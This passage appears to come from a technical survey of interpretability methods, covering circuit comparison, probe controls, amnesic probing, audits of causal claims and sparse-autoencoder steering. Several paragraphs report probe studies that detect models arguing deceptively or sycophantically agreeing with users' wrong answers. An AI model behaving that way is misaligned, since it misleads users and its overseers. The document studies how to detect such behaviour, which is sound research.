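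Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including edges that the search didn't select, so in effect they test a list of components rather than the subgraph itself. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Whether two circuits are the same

Researchers often compare circuits to find out whether two models, or two kinds of input, use the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this practice by using ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models, on the same copying task with common and rare tokens. The circuits had different edges for common and rare tokens, which looks like evidence of specialised mechanisms.

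But the edges that seemed specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from many subgraphs that work equally well, as one would expect from greedy pruning in a network with redundant paths. They also trained small transformers that did use two separate mechanisms, and the same analysis detected the difference, so the method can detect specialisation in at least some cases. They didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components.

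*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that EAP-IG finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. The paper develops a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

The method of comparison adds another problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of artificial proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero. Their measure was the Jaccard index,

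$$J(A,B) = \frac{\lvert A \cap B \rvert}{\lvert A \cup B \rvert}$$

applied to the ten highest-scoring items from each model. It is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing.

For attention heads, the index was 0.666, or about eight heads in common out of ten. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in a fixed order. If the same heads come first for both models, ties make the selections look alike. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. For groups of connections, the index was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

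This correction changed one of the paper's conclusions. The July 2026 abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* described the selected heads as one of two summaries that "stay stable". The random test then showed that the agreement between heads depends on how ties are broken, and the October version reports this.

High overlap can also be uninformative. Two extractions from the same sparse model had an overlap index of about 0.8 for groups of connections, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

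Sheng and Fu also extracted three types of subgraph: a compact circuit, a broader one that kept more of the surrounding structure, and the smallest tested subgraph that stayed within a limit on prediction error. They ranked three training conditions by circuit size. For the third type, the ranking changed when they raised the error limit from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one kind of training produces larger circuits could therefore depend on the error limit, a setting that readers rarely notice.

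Comparisons between circuits are fragile, but the extracted components still matter for the behaviour. Some components appeared in the compact circuits for proofs that combine rules but not in those for single rules. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed above 99 per cent. Sheng and Fu used artificial proofs and small models, so the numbers may differ in other settings.

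### Heads that pass three checks and fail a fourth

Circuit papers also assign roles to individual heads. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined the evidence for such roles in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He began with three common checks:

- Removing the head harms the task.
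- A probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
- Restoring the head's own activation repairs the damage.

He then added a harder test, which moves the activation into a prompt that requires a different computation. If a head carries "addition", its activation from an addition prompt should make the model add when the new prompt calls for subtraction.

One head in Qwen seemed a good candidate because it was the most important of five heads whose removal badly damaged answers to questions about clock times, and restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. As a control, moving its activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The activation therefore carried something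 general about the prompt rather than addition in particular, though without the control the first result would have looked like a successful transfer.

Other controls used prompts with the same answer but a different computation, or random changes of the same size. Quirke lists transfer test results for eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three checks. All eight failed. Five had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way, and the controls roughly matched the effects of the other three.

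A test that never succeeds might be broken, so Quirke also tried it where he expected it to work. Adding a function vector to Qwen raised success on comparison questions from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt didn't specify the task. The vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, which is closer to the main experiment. He also trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction three times, and in one run it formed a compact internal signal for the operation. Manipulating that signal switched the operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control.

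Neither result shows that the test could detect a portable operation in a real model's attention heads. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task and didn't examine perceptrons or larger groups of heads. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack a portable signal for the operation.

Quirke's results count against calling a head "the addition head" based on the first three checks alone, although the heads still belong in the circuit because they were necessary for the behaviour. The position test on the IOI heads was closer to his fourth check, because Wang and colleagues moved outputs between prompts and compared the effect with a matched control. This test supports their claim that those heads pass on a position, which removing the heads couldn't have done alone.

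### The case for partial circuits

A researcher could reasonably object that no circuit would meet all these demands. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of curve detectors leaves out a "long tail of smaller connections". Wang and colleagues left the perceptrons largely unexplained, although the model can't do the task without them, and skipped some checks for lack of time. Neither study would count as describing a circuit if the word required full reverse engineering.

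It would also exclude induction heads, which are among the best-known findings in the field. These heads help the model continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" occurred earlier. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to the induction circuit and five others. They tested whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform the other on a random prompt, whether removing the circuit removes the model's information about the task, and whether every edge in the circuit matters more than edges added at random.

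| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves nothing relevant outside | Has no spare edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the artificial circuits passed every test. Shi and colleagues found that the other four were still far from random subgraphs, so failing a strict test doesn't make a circuit worthless. Both papers use the name "minimality" for a test, but Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first to reveal a head's contribution, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one edge at a time from the intact circuit. An edge with a backup could pass the older test and fail the newer one, so the IOI circuit's failure on spare edges doesn't contradict the earlier result.

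Researchers can also make correct predictions from a partial circuit. Because the IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors if both names were repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model's error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. It was 0.4 per cent when the added sentence instead mentioned John, whose name was already repeated. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, but they thought of them by using it.

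How much testing a circuit needs therefore depends on how it will be used. A faithful subgraph from ACDC may be enough for a researcher choosing which heads to study next, but someone who wants to switch a behaviour off also needs evidence of completeness. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the heads that seemed to produce the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over.

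## Probes reported as circuits

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by intervening on the model, whereas a probe only reads its activations. A linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $A$ and $b$ are learned, and $p$ gives a probability for each label. As with the refusal probe described earlier, a high score shows only that the property is decodable. To call the result part of a circuit or mechanism is to claim more, usually that the network worked the property out and that later layers use it. A probe can score well when neither is true, and it can even do most of the work itself.

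### Control tasks

Activations usually retain much of the information in the input, so a flexible probe with enough training data can learn all sorts of labels from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this could explain a probe's accuracy. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For comparison they invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

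$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

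*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using control tasks for this. A control task gives a word the same tag everywhere, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task is therefore a lookup table, and the task may not resemble language much.

The control works because each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task more loosely, as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". If someone took this literally and drew a new label for each occurrence of a word, no probe could beat chance on new text, so nearly every accurate probe would look selective.

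*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea more carefully. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled-label control.

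### Probes on random networks

A selective probe may still be reading something that the network didn't compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, a probe could partly read the sentiment of film reviews from the untrained BERT described earlier.

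The paper proposes a test. Train the same probe on $B$ copies of the network with random weights, and count how many of them score at least as well as the trained network:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network, and $T_b$ is its score on copy $b$, which has random weights. A small $\hat p$ means that the probe rarely scores as well on the random copies as on the trained network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01.

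On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The control network had random layers but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

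A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. The paper points out that much of what a probe needs to identify parts of speech is already in the embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. Failing the test undermines only the claim that the trained layers produced the information.

### When a model ignores what a probe can read

A network may also compute something and then not use it, or at least not after the layer in question. Suppose a model reads film reviews and its activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second is 1 for a review in capital letters and −1 otherwise. The model's score for "good" over "bad" is three times the first coordinate.

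A probe along $w = (0, 1)$ identifies capital letters perfectly. To remove that direction from an activation, compute

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

| Review | Activation | Probe's answer | After removal | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, capitals | (1, 1) | Capitals | (1, 0) | 3, 3 |
| Favourable, lower case | (1, −1) | Lower case | (1, 0) | 3, 3 |
| Unfavourable, capitals | (−1, 1) | Capitals | (−1, 0) | −3, −3 |
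| Unfavourable, lower case | (−1, −1) | Lower case | (−1, 0) | −3, −3 |

The probe is right every time, and removing its direction never changes the score.

Removing a probe's direction can also mislead. If all the favourable reviews in the probe's training data were in capitals and all the others in lower case, the two coordinates would always match, and the probe might learn the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and erases the score, although the model never used capitalisation to compute it. Removal can also make a property the model uses look unused, because the model may have another copy of it.

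Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) partly address both problems in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for a property, remove the directions it uses from the activations, and repeat with new probes until none does appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Then they pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and check whether its predictions get worse. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. They also give the model the true labels back and retrain the output step, which should restore its performance if they removed only the intended property.

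They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
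| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with about 85 per cent accuracy and the ends with about 83 per cent, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model relied on the property.

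The other rows are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as destructive, so the drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The result for phrases depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in this experiment. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9, and removing the ends to 56.2, slightly more than random removal did. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer could still use the property in a nonlinear form.

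The same gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses appears in much larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes were at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer of both. Intervening along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but in the part of BAGEL that interprets its inputs, neither a single direction nor a set of 16 had a selective effect. The paper concludes that the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities.

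How researchers train a probe affects which direction they get. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that ordinary least squares gives too much weight to directions in which activations hardly vary but happen to correlate with the target. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces the influence of these directions. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, a stronger penalty produced directions that worked better in interventions, but only up to a point. A well-chosen penalty therefore makes a probe a better guide to what the model uses, but researchers need interventions to choose it.

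### Probe results described as mechanisms

We know of no clear example of a paper from 2025 or 2026 that calls a probe result alone a "circuit". Papers that call such a result "mechanistic" are easier to find.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, use the subtitle "a mechanistic approach to detecting deception". They asked six models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near chance on the smallest models and above 90 per cent on the best. They also used the iterative removal procedure from amnesic probing, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions from which a probe could detect deception. They present this as a check that the probes detect deception and not some correlated feature, but a correlated feature could also be spread over many directions, so the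 count doesn't rule one out. Elazar and colleagues passed the stripped activations on to the rest of the model, while Boxo and colleagues only trained further probes on them, which provides no evidence about what the models use. Their main claim, that probes can detect these arguments, doesn't need such evidence, and only the word "mechanistic" in the title suggests more than detection.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which studies models that come to agree with a user's wrong answer while they reason, makes a stronger claim. On Llama-8B, the paper states, "The probe captures mechanistic states", which it says probably involve suppressing the correct answer. Its evidence is that the probe beat text-only classifiers by 15.2 percentage points. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that the activations contain something the wording doesn't easily reveal. But it isn't evidence of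 suppression. Testing for that would require changing the activations and seeing whether the correct answer returned. On another model, Falcon-H1R, the text classifiers beat the probe by 8.7 points. The paper suggests that sycophancy in that model may be mostly a matter of wording, or that the "mechanistic signature" is in a component the probe didn't cover.

Other papers keep the two kinds of evidence apart. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) relies on probes in its section on "where sycophancy lives", but it then steers the model along the probes' directions to measure their effect. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) searches for a circuit only after checking on held-out prompts that intervening along a direction changes refusal or sycophancy, and it evaluates the circuit on separate questions. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) includes probing among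 mechanistic methods but notes that researchers commonly use it to shortlist components for later interventions.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) is unusually restrained in its claims. Its probes very accurately identified deceptive responses while a model was judging them. The paper then tested whether the same direction was active while the model was writing such responses. In one model, changing the prompt moved the probe's reading as much as changing from an honest to a deceptive response did. The paper therefore does "not claim that recognition is represented during generation".

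### How "mechanistic" widened

Whether a probe study is mechanistic depends on which meaning of the word one has in mind. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four:

| Meaning | What it covers | Does a study that only uses probes qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
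| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | If its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI | Yes |

They trace the spread to the history of two groups of researchers. One came from natural language processing and had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, with probing among its main tools. It held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. By the early 2020s it had debated correlation and causation at length, and had developed control tasks and amnesic probing in response.

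The other group began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. When Olah's collaborators moved on to language models in 2021, they attracted newcomers who often cared about the risks of advanced AI and shared their work on blogs and forums. Many of these newcomers didn't know the earlier literature, and researchers from the older group complained that they were reinventing existing methods. The newer group also used linear probes, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the old criticisms applied to those probes too, including the lack of causal grounding.

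By then the label "mechanistic" attracted students and funding, so researchers in the older group began to use it too. Saphra and Wiegreffe title their section on this "We are all mechanistic now". The label came to cover everything either group did, including probing, although what a probe measures had not changed.

Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives a definition close to the broad technical one: "using model internals to understand or explain behavior". A 2026 LessWrong post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, quotes this definition to help newcomers read older texts. It explains that "mech interp" used to mean reverse-engineering a network's internal mechanisms, which people now call "ambitious mech interp". Someone who reads an old prediction that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model therefore can't assume that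 it was about probes. The post describes the change in meaning as reasonable. One commenter asked whether people really use the term for linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and wrote that "if so, that seems perverse". The reply was "Yep", with a link to the posters from a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. This is only anecdotal evidence of usage, since nobody in the exchange counted the posters.

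Some papers state which meaning they intend. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites Saphra and Wiegreffe and uses "mechanistic interpretability" broadly, to include earlier work on language and vision. But it describes the field as a search for the mechanisms by which a model works, so it broadens the community more than it loosens the technical standard. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) lists linear probing first among "established mechanistic interpretability techniques", but claims only that a successful probe shows that information is linearly accessible. It also replaces activation patching with a procedure that needs less computation and never restores the clean activations. It gives this procedure its own name and warns that the results are correlational.

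The widening of "mechanistic" is different from name drift. A reader can check whether a later paper on function vectors omits a step, because "function vector" refers to a procedure, but "mechanistic interpretability" refers to a field that no single step defines. Boxo and colleagues accurately call their method a linear probe. However, a reader who knows the older, narrower meaning of "mechanistic" may expect a causal test that the broader meaning doesn't require. Probes are the least clear case so far because the method has kept its name and meaning while the words around it have come to suggest a stronger result.

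### Two audits of causal claims

Two groups have tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs. Applied to the earlier example of refusal, with $h$ as the activation and $y$ as whether the model refuses, it looks like this:

| Rung | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | $p(y \mid h)$ |
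| Intervention | Does setting them to $\tilde h$ change how often the model refuses? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this prompt, $x_0$, if the activation had been $\tilde h$? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ |

Probing is on the bottom rung, and patching and steering are on the middle one. The audit covered 186 claims in 50 papers, which were chosen to span the main methods, not at random. It assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

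Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent. Of these gaps, 76 were of one rung and 23 were of two. When Joshi and colleagues excused gaps that depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the figure fell to 47 per cent. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original ratings with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's, which fell below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 per cent (DeepSeek V3) to 66 per cent (Mistral Large). Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42 per cent when it worked from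 a fixed prompt. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84 per cent needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues warn that the models may share biases from similar training data, so they could agree and still be wrong.

The coding rules matter as much as the raters. The audit counted a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". It also placed "X encodes Y" two rungs higher than the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers, which treats it as a claim about association. Only methods on the bottom rung can produce two-rung gaps, and only 36 claims in the sample relied on those methods, so the rating of this one verb could greatly change the number of two-rung gaps. The one-rung gaps are open to dispute because they depend on when patching amounts to a counterfactual, which Joshi and colleagues list as an open question. Patching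 may qualify because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with a changed activation, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial.

Joshi and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how readers could misinterpret claims, and say it shouldn't count as evidence that the findings are wrong. The result also doesn't single out probes. The applied category, which covers papers built mainly on linear probes, had the lowest average gap rate, at 0.35, compared with 0.64 for circuit discovery. One of the two papers that Joshi and colleagues name as models of careful wording is about probes that monitor a production system.

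Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked 30 papers and found none with a section dedicated to identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. For a probe combined with ablation, one such assumption is that the ablation removes everything the model encodes about the property.

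Two people coded the 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract rarely shows whether the main text has a particular section, so their coding is weak evidence about the full papers. In a smaller audit, one person searched the main texts of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, though six discussed their assumptions in part.

The two coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement). They disagreed mainly about whether informal remarks on limitations counted as partial disclosure, and neither recorded a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper. They also judged whether each paper offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it. Kappa for this was 0.43, and 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did so, depending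 on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say the numbers don't estimate how common the practice is.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of a claim with the method in the same paper, and Lin and Liu looked for a statement of assumptions, so neither audit counts name drift. Joshi and colleagues would find no gap in a paper that called a mean-difference vector a function vector and claimed only that it steers. Counting name drift would mean collecting papers that use the same name for a method and comparing their procedures with the original.

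## Steering with sparse autoencoders: a verdict on one version

In the cases so far, a procedure got more credit than its evidence supported because of its name. A name can also lead people to blame other versions of a method for one version's failure. Nadaf's diagonal lens failed to find certain answers, and he reported this as a failure of the tuned lens. Similarly, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested one way of steering with sparse autoencoders and concluded in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

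### From a dictionary to a steered sentence

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

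Here $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Training reduces the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalising the use of too many entries at once. Each entry is a feature. The encoder determines which inputs switch the feature on, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $v_f$, is the direction the feature adds to the activation.

Training doesn't give the features any meaning, so researchers label them afterwards. Usually a language model reads the passages on which a feature was most active and writes a short description. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. To steer towards a concept, a researcher picks a feature with a suitable label and adds its direction at one layer:

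$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

The number $m_f$ is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

A researcher steering with a sparse autoencoder has to choose the dictionary, feature, layer and strength, none of which the name specifies. The name hasn't drifted, because nobody has dropped a step from the method, but readers may take a result for one set of choices as a result for all of them.

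### What AxBench tested

AxBench has two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to tell whether a text contains a concept. In steering, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

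A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later used the same scoring, gives some examples. When the model was steered with an alcohol feature and asked for the French for "good evening", it answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. This earned 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When it was steered with a China feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it produced a guide to Beijing, which scored 2 for concept but 0 overall.

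Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's labels and steered with the feature that carried each label. They chose a steering strength for each concept using some instructions and scored it on others. The first six rows below give their steering scores for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The last two rows come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

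| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
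| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting did far better at steering than any sparse autoencoder, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on detection either. The concepts came from the dictionary's own labels, so every concept had a feature, but a wrong label hurts only the sparse autoencoders. The trained methods learn from examples of whatever the label describes, while the feature may do something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality is a limitation.

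They also chose features without using the labels, picking the one that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This hardly changed the steering scores. Bad labels are therefore not the whole problem, unless the feature that best detects a concept is also a poor choice for steering towards it.

### Features that read and features that write

Arad and colleagues argue that it is. They first apply the logit lens to a feature's direction $v_f$, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce those tokens. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and compute

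$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in $P$ over the unsteered model.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has a low input score and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both.

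The distinction also complicates the word "monosemantic", which researchers use for a feature with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria in use, including firing on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. The "primary" feature seems to fire on a coherent set of inputs, but that did not predict what it would do when amplified. The paper counts only two criteria as part of the word's meaning: the unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation.

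To test selection, Arad and colleagues first counted how often steered texts contained a feature's listed tokens. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did not raise the average. The comparison is clean but somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

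### How much of the improvement is selection

On AxBench they report a nearly threefold improvement, from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. However, their rerun without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the reported improvement was present without the filter.

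Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, where AxBench used GPT-4o-mini, and drew instructions from three datasets, depending on whether the concept concerned text, mathematics or code. AxBench also adds the feature's direction to the activation, while they raised the feature's value inside the autoencoder and passed on the reconstruction, so the model lost whatever the autoencoder couldn't rebuild.

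The arithmetic may matter more than any of these. AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, takes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five texts and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one text has the concept but ignores the instruction, another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, and both are fluent:

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
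|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second text | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ratings averaged first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The first method gives this concept 0 and the second gives it 1.2, although neither text did what the user wanted. Averaging first never gives a lower score for the same ratings, so it could account for some of the gap between the two unfiltered results. The published scores for LoRA and the other baselines didn't get the same benefit.

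The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average. When a concept's labelled feature scores badly, the filter drops the concept rather than looking for a better feature. If one concept scores 0.6 and another 0, dropping the second raises the average from 0.3 to 0.6 without improving the steering of either. The baselines' averages still include every concept. The result is therefore useful support for using the output score to predict which features will steer, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders are "competitive with supervised methods" for a user who starts with a concept in mind.

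Searching for replacement features would have tested that. Computing an output score takes about six seconds on one graphics processor, so scoring all of the roughly 16,000 features in one of these dictionaries would take a little over a day. A researcher could then look for a high-scoring feature for each concept the filter dropped.

### Other dictionaries and other rules

The poor steering results for sparse autoencoders extend well beyond Gemma Scope's dictionaries. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 new sparse autoencoders on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Without selection, these averaged between 0.133 and 0.171 on AxBench's steering measure, close to the original scores.

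The verdict doesn't extend to every rule for choosing features. On the same dictionaries, selection by output score raised the averages to between 0.233 and 0.292. A new rule, which selects the features that most change how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, raised them to between 0.289 and 0.399. Both rules kept the same number of features, so this comparison is fairer than one between studies. But the new rule's procedure tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best, which probably inflates its results, and both rules again work by leaving features out.

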